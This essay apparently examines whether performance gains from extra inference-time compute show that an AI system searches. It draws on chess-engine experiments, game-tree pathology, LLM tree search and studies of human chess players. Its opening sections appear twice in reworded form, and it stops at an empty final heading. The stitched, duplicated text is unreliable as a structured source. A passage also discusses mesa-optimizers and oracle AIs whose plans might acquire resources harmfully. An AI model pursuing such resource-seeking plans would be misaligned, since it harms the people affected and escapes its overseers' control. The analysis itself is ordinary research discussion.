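# Returns to inference-time compute as evidence of search

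## The inference from rising or flat performance to search

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained system uses to work on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A chess program can take ten seconds over a move instead of one. A language model can write several pages of reasoning before it answers, or answer the same question fifty times. A returns curve plots performance against inference-time compute, with the trained system held fixed. Some returns curves keep rising over a wide range of compute, while others are flat almost from the start.

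People read these curves as evidence about what goes on inside the system. One inference runs: performance rises with inference-time compute, so the system searches, meaning that it generates options, evaluates them and picks one. The other runs: performance stays flat, so the system only applies heuristics that it learned in training. Both have some pull, since someone who weighs up alternatives ought to gain from having longer to do it, and someone who answers by reflex ought not to. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) has a recent example of the first. The researchers ran one language model at two settings of reasoning effort in a board game. At the higher setting the trees of moves in its written reasoning were larger and it won more often, and because the model was otherwise identical they took this as causal evidence that search effort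 drives the gain. (The setting also changed how much the model wrote, which is a different thing from how much it searched.)

Performance that rises with inference-time compute does not establish search, because the extra compute can be used in other ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists three uses: extending one line of reasoning, generating several complete candidates, and exploring a structured space of intermediate states. Only the third necessarily involves search. A longer line of reasoning may not compare any options, and generating several candidates is not search unless something chooses among them.

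### What counts as search

Search means generating several options, predicting the outcome of each and choosing among them on that basis. A learned heuristic is a mapping from situation to response that a system acquired in training and applies without comparing options. For example, a driver searches if she looks up three routes home, estimates the time for each and takes the fastest. She may get home sooner with a heuristic, such as turning left at the church because she has learned that this is the way home.

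Much of the later discussion starts from a stricter definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Being an optimizer is therefore a matter of internal structure and "not a property of its input-output behavior". Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in but runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. A returns curve describes only input-output behaviour, so on this definition it can at most be evidence of search and cannot settle whether a system searches.

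Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thought that this definition covered only one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer as it flies and cannot go back to try a different approach. The missile may even use a simple model to predict where its target is going and still steer by a formula, so a system can predict the future without searching. A chess program is a controller in the game, since it cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection, trying out many internally before playing one. Demski ended up half-inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and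 one of Hubinger's co-authors agreed in the comments.

A definition of search wide enough to cover every search algorithm excludes almost nothing, so a system would count as searching whatever its performance curve looked like. One such definition counts any process that starts from a set of possibilities and keeps revising the set until a single action is left. That covers tree search in chess, but also gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which holds only one candidate and keeps adjusting it. Arguably it even covers a thermostat, which chooses between "up" and "down". johnswentworth (2022) ran into a version of this problem in *What's General-Purpose Search*. He defined general-purpose search as something that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it, and a commenter objected that inverting a matrix to fit a line through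 data would seem to qualify.

But he chose a broad definition because people rarely plan by listing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. Someone fitting in a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free slot in the calendar, because free time is scarcer than stores, and then picks a store nearby. An investigator who looked only for comparisons between complete plans would miss this kind of planning. The sensible compromise is to still require the system to compare options by predicted outcome, but to let an option be a partial plan or the solution to a subproblem.

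A policy network is a neural network that maps a position directly to a probability for each legal move. It need not predict where any move leads, so producing those probabilities is not in itself search. A program does search, one move deep, if it scores each position reachable in one move with a value network (a network that estimates how good a position is) and plays the move that leads to the best one.

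### Why the question comes up

Part of the interest comes from an old argument about whether an advanced AI would be safe if it only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building tools instead of agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes him as saying that a tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter and summarizes the calculation for the user, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and executes the action. Karnofsky also sketched the tool in code, which Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The code loops through every possible action, predicts and scores its outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far, so the tool itself performs a search. Yudkowsky pointed out that a real route planner could not check every route and would use something like A*, which extends the most promising partial routes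 first, so the answer depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the goal.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, takes this further. Suppose someone asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources on that scale are bad for people, so the danger comes from how the plan is chosen, no matter who carries it out. One commenter replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument has the same structure, but its conclusion is now plainly false, so the original conclusion must depend on some feature of the harder task that the argument does not identify. Another commenter suggested that chess is safe because programmers can describe the whole space that the engine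 searches and confine it there. That seems right to me as far as it goes, and it means that what a system searches over matters at least as much to the worry as the fact that it searches.

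## The inference from rising or flat performance to search

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained system spends on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A chess program can use more of it by taking ten seconds over a move instead of one, and a language model can do so by writing several pages of reasoning before it answers or by answering the same question fifty times. A returns curve plots the performance of a fixed trained system against the inference-time compute it uses. Some returns curves keep rising over a wide range of compute, while others are flat almost from the start.

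People read these curves as evidence about what goes on inside the system. One inference runs: performance rises with inference-time compute, so the system searches, meaning that it generates options, evaluates them and picks one. The other runs: performance stays flat, so the system only applies heuristics that it learned in training. Both have some pull, since someone who weighs up alternatives ought to gain from having longer to do it, and someone who answers by reflex ought not to. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) has a recent example of the first. The researchers ran one language model at two settings of reasoning effort in a board game. At the higher setting the trees of moves in its written reasoning were larger and it won more often, and because the model was otherwise identical they took this as causal evidence that search effort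 drives the gain. (The setting also changed how much the model wrote, which is a different thing from how much it searched.)

Performance that rises with inference-time compute does not establish that a model is searching, because the extra compute can be used in other ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists three uses: extending one line of reasoning, generating several complete candidates, and exploring a structured space of intermediate states. Only the last, as described, is necessarily search. A longer line of reasoning may not compare any options, and generating several candidates is not search unless something chooses among them.

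### What counts as search

Search means generating several options, evaluating them by predicted outcome and choosing among them. A learned heuristic is a mapping from situation to response that a system acquired in training and applies without comparing options. For example, a driver searches by looking up three routes home, estimating the time for each and taking the fastest. Another driver might turn left at the church because they have learned that this is the way home. That is a heuristic, and it may well get them home sooner than searching would.

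Much of the later discussion starts from the stricter definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. According to the paper, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in very reliably but runs no algorithm; its designer did the searching. A returns curve shows only input-output behaviour, so on this definition it can be at most a symptom of search and cannot settle whether a system searches.

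Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thought this definition covered only one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process acts in the world as events unfold and cannot go back to try a different approach. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into steering as it flies. A thermostat is a controller too. The missile may even use a simple model to predict where its target is going and still steer by a formula, so a system can predict the future without searching. A chess program is a controller in the game, since every move counts, but it also performs selection internally by trying out a great many moves before playing one. Demski was half-inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analysing a system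 instead of two kinds of system, and one of Hubinger's co-authors agreed in the comments.

Search could be defined as any process that starts from a set of possibilities and keeps revising the set until one action remains. This covers tree search in chess, but also gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which holds only one candidate and keeps adjusting it. It arguably even covers a thermostat choosing between "up" and "down". Under a definition wide enough to include every search algorithm, almost any system counts as searching, whether its performance rises or stays flat with more inference-time compute. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) drew a similar objection. It defines general-purpose search as something that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it, and a commenter objected that inverting a matrix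 to get a least-squares fit would seem to qualify.

But he had a reason for using a broad definition. People rarely plan by listing complete plans and eliminating the bad ones. Someone fitting in a trip to the grocery store first finds a free slot in their calendar, because free time is scarcer than stores, and then picks a nearby store. An investigator who looked only for comparisons between complete plans would miss this. The sensible compromise is to still require that the system compare options by predicted outcome, but to let an option be a partial plan or the solution to a subproblem.

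A policy network is a neural network that maps a position directly to a probability for each legal move. Producing those probabilities is not in itself search, because the network need not predict where any move leads. Another program might use a value network, which estimates how good a position is, to score each position reachable in one move, and then play the move that leads to the best score. That program does search, one move deep.

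### Why the question comes up

Part of the interest comes from an old argument about whether an advanced AI would be safe if it only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes him as saying that both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, but a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky also sketched the tool in code, which Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The code loops through every possible action, predicts and scores its outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far. The tool therefore performs a search, even though it only gives advice. Yudkowsky pointed out that a real route planner does not check every route. He would start from something like A*, an algorithm that extends the most promising partial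 routes first. With the faster variants, the answer depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the goal.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, the writer of the grocery example, takes this further. Suppose someone asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. The argument is that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values. The danger therefore comes from how the plan is chosen, whoever carries it out, and it can arise even if nobody trained the system to produce such a plan. A commenter replied by swapping "cure cancer" for "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument then has the same structure but clearly fails, so the danger must depend on something about the harder task that the argument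 leaves unidentified. Another commenter suggested that chess is safe because programmers can describe the whole space that the engine searches and confine it there. If so, the danger depends at least as much on what the system searches over as on the fact that it searches.

Then there is generalization. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has to find heuristics that hold up in every situation the system will meet, whereas a system that searches only has to find a good action for the situation in front of it. They put this into a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Training can supply *P* bits in total, and there are *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. A system that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs training *f*(*x*) bits to produce, and whatever remains goes into heuristics, spread over all *N*.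 Each situation then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. Take invented numbers: *P* is 1,000, and every bit of run-time search costs 100 bits of training, so that 10 bits of search use up the whole budget. With 10 kinds of situation, pure heuristics give 100 bits to each and pure search gives 10. With 1,000 kinds, pure heuristics give 1 bit and pure search still gives 10. So variety favours search. The model assumes a great deal, as its inventors say, and they also name a pressure in the other direction: a penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance.

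Some people may find the absence of search reassuring because a system without it should be worse at coming up with strategies that its training never rewarded. The co-author who commented on Demski's essay gave roughly this reason, with low confidence, for caring about selection. He argued that on a very different input a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely just to stop working. He added that harm ultimately comes from behaviour, and Demski thought that a powerful controller without any search might still be badly misaligned, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal. Taking comfort in a flat curve therefore requires two inferences, from the curve to the absence of search and from that absence to safety, and both are shaky.

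### How much a curve should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem gives the right way to think about the step from curve to search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states it in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which for a medical test is the true positive rate over the false positive rate. For returns curves this becomes:

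posterior odds of search = prior odds of search × P(curve | search) / P(curve | no search)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of searching systems show a rising curve and 60% of other systems do too. Seeing a rising curve then multiplies the odds that a system searches by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Even odds would become 3 to 2, a probability of only 60%. If only 10% of the other systems had rising curves, the same observation would multiply the odds by 9. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often systems improve with more compute for reasons unrelated to search, which people tend to overlook.

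Such reasons are not exotic. The old method for finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess, say 1, and keeps replacing it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. That gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, closer at every step, and nowhere does the method compare two options. (On the wide definition it would count as search, which is another reason not to use the wide definition.)

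With the invented numbers, 90% of searchers and 60% of non-searchers show a rise, so 10% of searchers and 40% of non-searchers have flat curves. A flat curve therefore multiplies the odds of search by 0.25, lowering a 50% probability to 20%, which makes it stronger evidence than a rise. But this depends on searchers rarely having flat curves. If 30% of them did, a flat curve would multiply the odds by 0.75, making it only weak evidence against search.

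A system that searches can still show flat performance as compute increases. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) tested language-model planners on a small text-based navigation game with part of its state hidden. The plain search planners used many more tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's output) as they searched deeper, but their average reward stayed below zero. The paper attributes this to errors in the planners' model of the game, which more search did not correct. When the planner could draw on facts about the game, extra compute did improve its decisions. Performance can also stay flat on an easy task, because the first option the system considers is already the right one.

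Whether performance looks flat also depends on how it is measured. A system that solves 99% of its puzzles has almost no room to improve its score. Performance in games is usually measured in Elo, which rates players only relative to their opponents. A lead of *D* points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. The expected score is about 91% for a 400-point lead and about 64% for a 100-point lead. Elo has no built-in ceiling, so it can keep registering gains for longer, provided there are opponents strong enough to reveal them.

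Multiplying the odds of search by 1.5 for each new curve is legitimate only if the curves are independent given whether the system searches. Two curves from the same system usually aren't, because if something other than search made the system improve on one set of puzzles, it will probably do the same on the next. Systems already known to search, or not to, are more useful. A conventional chess engine's source code shows that it searches, so its curve helps estimate P(curve | search). Curves from systems that cannot compare options help estimate P(curve | no search).

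### The whole system and the network inside it

A whole system may search even if the trained network inside it does not. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, consists of a neural network and a tree search that programmers wrote around it. Tree search explores sequences of moves and replies and passes their evaluations back to the current position. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the network played much better with the search attached than without it, and that performance rose with thinking time. The whole system searches, but its rising performance is not evidence that the network does, because the programmers' tree search used the extra time.

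A returns curve is hard to define for a raw policy network alone. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It uses a fixed number of layers and takes about the same amount of computation for a hard position as for an easy one. Someone with extra time can only run the network again, and must then decide what to do with the second output. So the lack of any gain from extra time is not evidence about whether the layers carry out a small search within a single pass.

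*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that a transformer, the design behind most language models, searches within a single forward pass. Information only moves upward through the layers, which strictly limits the number of sequential steps. A layer also cannot run again within the same pass, so a search that evaluates positions five times in succession needs five separately learned evaluators. The rival account is that the network uses a large collection of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues, however, guessed that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. If so, strong play from a raw network would be evidence of search even without a curve showing how performance changes with inference compute, unless the network was trained to reproduce the results of a separate search, a process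 called distillation.

NicholasKees and janus thought that success at chess-like problems should raise one's credence in search somewhat, but that only looking inside the network could tell the two accounts apart. Looking inside can also mislead, because an investigator may find information that the network never uses, or miss candidate moves stored in a form the investigator did not think to look for.

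Some systems fall between a single pass and a program with a hand-written search. A network with memory can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, and at least one such network, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, does better when researchers run extra passes before it moves. A language model runs one forward pass per token and takes its earlier output as input, so it can perform far more sequential steps over a whole response than in a single pass. If a user asks it to list ten options, score each and choose one, the process may well be a search, whether or not the layers search within a single pass.

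## Chess engines: the returns curve when search is certain

Conventional chess engines certainly search, so they show what curve search produces, and how often that curve is something other than a steady rise.

### Minimax on a small tree

Most engines use some form of minimax. The program looks ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one side), scores the positions it reaches there with an evaluation function, and carries the scores back on the assumption that each side will choose whatever is best for it. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, define the value of a position at depth *d* roughly as follows:

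- if the game is over, the actual result;
- if *d* = 0, the evaluation function's estimate;
- on the program's move, the highest value at depth *d* − 1 among the positions it can move to;
- on the opponent's move, the lowest.

Suppose White can capture a pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each. The invented scores below are in pawns, from White's side.

| White's move | Score straight after it | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value at two plies |
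|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | +1 | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Castle | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A one-ply search captures the pawn, but a two-ply search castles, because Black would answer the capture with the reply that leaves White three pawns down. If the program has already examined castling, it can reject the capture as soon as it finds the −3, skipping Black's other reply if it hasn't examined it yet. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer with less computation.

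The −3 is still an estimate. A search that reached the end of every game would play perfectly, but this is infeasible in chess, so a deeper search just replaces estimates of nearby positions with estimates of positions further ahead. Whether this improves the choice of move has to be tested.

### Belle and the argument over diminishing returns

Ken Thompson tested how playing strength changes with search depth using Belle, his chess machine, which was then the computer world champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) recounts the results. In 1982 Thompson played versions of Belle that differed by one ply against each other, from 3 plies up to 8, with 20 games at each step. An extra ply was worth 246 Elo on average. The next year he and Joe Condon played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, and the average gain was 217 Elo per ply. Strength rose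 almost linearly with depth, and later experimenters found similar gains with other programs, roughly 200 Elo per ply.

This was a surprise, since nearly everyone had expected the benefit of more search to taper off. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the straight lines misleading and attributed them to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. According to Heinz, they argued that the programs' many errors and the length of self-play games hid the diminishing returns. Presumably they meant that a small advantage per move has many chances to decide a long game.

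*Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) raised a better objection, that the experiments had too few games. It reanalysed the published experiments in chess, checkers and Othello and concluded that none had shown diminishing returns with statistical confidence. By Heinz's formula, a 75% score over 20 games has a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%, or an advantage of about 40 to 480 Elo points. A curve could bend a great deal within that interval. Heinz estimated that it would take 400 games per program version to show diminishing returns and at least 1,000 to measure them well.

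So he ran the experiment at that scale, playing 17,150 games with the commercial engine Fritz 6. In 2,500 of them, Fritz played an identical copy of itself to check that the opening book was fair. In the rest, Fritz played at each search depth against a copy searching at the next lower depth.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side's score | Elo gain | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
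| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% |

The 95% intervals for the two shallowest matches lie wholly above those for the four deepest, so the returns do diminish. How fast they diminish is less certain, because the data are also consistent with a constant gain up to 8 plies followed by a smaller constant gain, though Heinz thought this highly unlikely. The gain shrank because the deeper side won less often and drew more often at 12 plies than at 6, while losing about as often.

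Another kind of experiment counts how often an engine's preferred move changes when it searches one ply deeper. Heinz describes a 1997 test on 347 positions in which the engine Crafty changed its preferred move at a steady rate of about 15% to 17% from 9 plies to 14. His own program, DarkThought, still changed its choice about 15% of the time at 16 plies. If Fritz behaved similarly, deeper search kept changing its moves as often as before, but the changes improved its play less. A returns curve can therefore flatten even while deeper search continues to change the engine's moves.

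Guid and Bratko (2007) measured how returns to search diminished for three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The pattern depended on the value of the position and the quality of the engine's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. Chess search therefore has no single returns curve, and the measured curve depends partly on which positions are tested.

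### What a doubling of time is worth now

Elo per ply is an awkward measure because the work needed to search one more ply varies so much. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from Stockfish's developers, lists how many positions each version of the engine examines to reach a given nominal depth from the start of a game. Stockfish 17 examines about 0.6 million positions to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30, so the ten extra plies take about ten times the work. Stockfish 9 examines 208 million to reach depth 30. Returns per doubling of time, or of positions searched, are easier to compare.

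Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured one trained program over an unusually wide range. The program pairs a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends its budget one path at a time and returns more often to promising moves. Without search the network played at 1,658 Elo. With 100 searches per move the program reached 2,456, with 1,000 it reached 2,925, with 10,000 it reached 3,114 and with 100,000 it reached 3,251. The last tenfold increase works out at about 41 Elo per doubling, against about 141 between 100 and 1,000 searches. (Each match had only 100 games, and the larger budgets explored several paths at once, so the curve isn't a pure measure of extra search.)

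Braun also trained a network 13 times smaller to imitate the first. The smaller network gained more from the last tenfold increase, 176 Elo against 137, but with 100,000 searches it was still weaker than the large one with 1,000. A curve can therefore be steep because the system has more room to improve.

Stockfish, which regularly wins engine championships and is now at version 19, is much closer to the top of the scale. In an older result on *Useful data*, one version played 1,000 games against itself, with eight times as much time for one side. The side with more time won 561 games and lost 5, a gain of 218 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. In a newer set of matches, Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17 with extra time, and its gain was measured by how much Stockfish 17's lead shrank. Going from four to eight minutes a game, plus a few seconds per move, gained Stockfish 14 42 Elo from lopsided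 openings but only 12 from balanced ones.

The engine and the extra time were the same in both cases. The results differ mostly because balanced openings produce far more draws, which pull any Elo difference towards zero. The developers have another measure that avoids this problem by pairing games played from the same opening with colours reversed, then comparing how many pairs each engine wins and ignoring tied pairs. On that scale, the same doubling is worth 48 points from the lopsided openings and 53 from the balanced ones, so much of the apparent flatness came from the draws. Not all of it did, since the equivalent doubling was worth 57 and 61 points in games six times faster.

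The curve can look flat with enough time and balanced openings. The forum thread *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* reports a test by Mark Young in which Stockfish 14 played itself, with an hour for one side and five minutes for the other, and all twelve games were drawn. A twelve-game test could easily miss a gain of some tens of Elo, but someone who knew nothing about the program's code might well have concluded that extra time did not improve its play.

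Blass (2026) overstated the general point in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* when he told other chess programmers that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. The Stockfish matches show otherwise, at least for fast games and for a version several releases old. Other programmers replied that gains must shrink in any game as play approaches perfection, which is surely right. Blass also described a game of 20 chess moves whose winner depends on whether the number of possible 50-ply continuations from the final position is odd or even. The result can't be predicted from earlier positions, and calculating it would take far longer than the players have, so an engine would play no better with two hours than with one. Its curve would be flat even though its play was far from perfect.

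Returns also diminish, without the draws, in a game that leaves more room for improvement. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tests Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to. The researchers doubled its time seven times, from a sixteenth of a second per move to eight seconds, and played 10,000 games for each doubling. The side with more time scored between 56% and 57% for each of the first three doublings, a gain of about 46 Elo each, and 52.4% for the last, a gain of about 17 Elo.

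### Games in which deeper search makes play worse

A returns curve can also fall. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, deeper minimax search makes decisions more and more random, so long as it does not reach the end of the game. In these games every position has *m* + *n* moves. Wherever the choice matters, *m* of the moves are right and *n* are wrong, so a player choosing at random is right with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). The evaluation function makes errors independently from one position to the next. Nau showed that for almost every such function, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*,

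P(correct choice at depth *d*) → *m*/(*m* + *n*) as *d* grows.

Minimax search can make an evaluation less accurate. Wilson and colleagues calculated the effect of searching one ply, with two moves available, using an evaluation function that labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time. If both moves win, the search gets the position wrong only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If one wins and one loses, the error rate is 9%. If both lose, one wrong evaluation is enough to make the position look won, so the error rate rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It rises because minimax chooses the move with the best evaluation, and when all the moves are bad, that evaluation is often wrong.

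In Nau's games such positions occur at every level, so the errors compound. If we carry the probabilities up the tree with *m* = *n* = 1 and the same 10% error, the program chooses correctly 90% of the time at one ply, 83% at three, 73% at five and about 53% at ten. At ten ply, both moves usually get the same score, so the program has to pick one at random.

Chess has many positions in which every move loses, and Wilson and colleagues expect any interesting game to have them, since otherwise one player could never win. Yet deeper search plainly helps in chess. The most widely accepted explanation is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. When a player is a queen ahead, they are still a queen ahead in most of the positions that follow, so the scores after a good move stay different from those after a bad one. Researchers have built artificial games with this resemblance, and in several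 of them the pathology disappeared. Judea Pearl, who invented one of the standard pathological games, doubted that real games have enough of it. He instead credited traps, which are moves that end the game abruptly and so give the search some exact values at shallow depth.

Nau thought that most games have a pathological tendency, in which deeper search makes decisions worse, but that other factors override it. To address this tendency, Wilson and colleagues built a search that tracks its probability of error and keeps the direct evaluation of a position when searching further would be less reliable. Their search did not get worse with depth in artificial games where ordinary minimax did.

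Monte Carlo tree search can go wrong in a different way, because it averages the values of the positions it has visited, whereas minimax takes the best or the worst. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games with an adjustable "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one loses. They proved that at a critical rate of 1, a larger budget makes the search worse if its exploration setting is high enough, even when it evaluates every position perfectly. A high setting spreads the visits evenly over the tree. With two moves per position, the opponent is winning in about two thirds of the positions at deep levels where the opponent is to move. This fraction is the same below the right move and the wrong one, so averaging over these positions doesn't help the program choose between them.

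In their experiments, with searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations, a critical rate of 1 produced pathology at every setting they tried. At 0.9 it appeared mainly when there were many moves and the search explored evenly, and at 0.5 it had almost disappeared. Using Stockfish, they estimated that the critical rate in real chess was above 0.9 in some 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. Chess engines nevertheless keep improving with more search time, so the artificial games must lack something that prevents pathology in chess, though it is still not entirely clear what. Ordinary minimax also did worse in these games than the usual explanations predict.

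### A language-model search that got worse with a larger budget

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result outside artificial games, using an AlphaZero-style tree search around Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Each "move" was a line of reasoning, and a value network estimated from the text so far how likely the solution was to be correct. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 56.0% with a budget of up to 2,000 tokens, 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000, and 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. The score at the largest budget was about the same as the 53.4% achieved by sampling 32 answers and letting the value network choose one, which took 3,500 tokens.

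When they looked at the search trees behind wrong answers, the researchers found that the program kept returning to a few early favourites. Its final choice favoured the most-visited option, and a bigger budget made the imbalance worse. (In Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem the trouble is too much exploration, so there's no general cure in exploring more or exploring less.)

ReSCALE changed how the search divides its budget among the candidates for the next step. It gives every candidate an equal share, drops the worse half, divides the next share among the rest and repeats. With eight candidates and 24 trial searches, each candidate gets one, then the best four get two each, then the best two get four each. ReSCALE also uses a different kind of random noise to pick the candidates, and a modified rule deeper in the tree. It kept the same language model and value network. With these changes,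 accuracy on GSM8K rose with the budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4%. On Game24, where the task is to make 24 out of four numbers, the old search fell from 84.3% to 82.9% at the largest budget, while ReSCALE reached 85.3%. The 1.4-point drop is only a little larger than the typical variation between settings, about one point. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the halving procedure lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the new noise lowered it by 1.7.

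The old and new versions both search, yet on the same problems the curve falls for one and rises for the other. A flat or falling curve is therefore weaker evidence against search than it seems, unless the investigator knows that the system still had room to improve and that its evaluations were good enough for extra search to help. An investigator can test both conditions from outside the network. If the system had hit a ceiling, the curve will rise again on harder problems or against stronger opponents. If poor evaluations were misdirecting the search, a better evaluator or a different selection rule may make the curve rise again. The second test requires a search procedure with replaceable parts, which engines have but trained networks usually lack.

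## Human chess players short of time

Psychologists can't directly observe how much strong chess players search, so they have had to infer it from play. One method was to give players less time. Time pressure should hurt their play a lot if they choose moves by looking ahead, but only a little if they mostly recognise the right move. In several studies, psychologists found that it hurt only a little and concluded that chess skill is mainly recognition. The same reasoning is used to infer that a model searches little when its performance barely improves with more inference-time compute.

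### Chunks and look-ahead

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published an early study of how chess players think. He found that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but focused on promising ones much earlier. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot thought the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

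In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this into chunking theory. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces held in long-term memory, and recognising one brings to mind a move that goes with it. Another psychologist, Dennis Holding, thought that search, evaluation and general knowledge mattered more. In an experiment that supported his view, stronger players remembered positions with randomly placed pieces no better than weaker players did, but they were still better at searching for the best move.

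Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, answered that Holding had misread the theory. They held that a player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the position that would follow, and uses them to choose the next move to consider. A memory test that covers only the position on the board can't rule this out. A player who thinks this way is searching, because recognition only supplies the options and the player still has to look ahead and compare them. So the two camps mostly disagreed about how much recognition and search each contribute to skill, and they tried to measure this by studying play under time pressure.

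### Kasparov against several opponents at once

In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall asked two grandmasters to grade moves from speed games and normal games. The grades were only slightly lower for speed games. But the grades also did not distinguish masters from ordinary club players in normal games, so an effect of time could easily have gone undetected.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used ratings instead. They studied world champion Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he faced four to eight opponents simultaneously. Kasparov had much less time per move than in a tournament, but he played only slightly below his usual rating. They concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in skill at this level than looking ahead does.

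Lassiter (2000) commented on this conclusion, and Gobet and Simon's reply added four more matches. With these included, Kasparov's median performance was 2,682 Elo. The middle half of his results spanned about 204 points, so the median of a few matches is not a precise estimate. His tournament rating in those years ranged from about 2,700 to a little over 2,800, so the drop was around 100 points or less.

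Whether a 100-point drop is slight depends on how much a player who relied on search would have lost. If Kasparov had a sixth of his normal time, which is about 2.6 halvings, the drop works out to about 39 points per halving. Braun's chess program, which runs a tree search, gained about 41 points per doubling at its largest budgets. The comparison is rough because the program's ratings come from a different pool of opponents. But a player who relied heavily on search and was already well into diminishing returns would probably lose about this much, so the drop is poor evidence that Kasparov relied mainly on recognition.

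### Grandmasters' blunders

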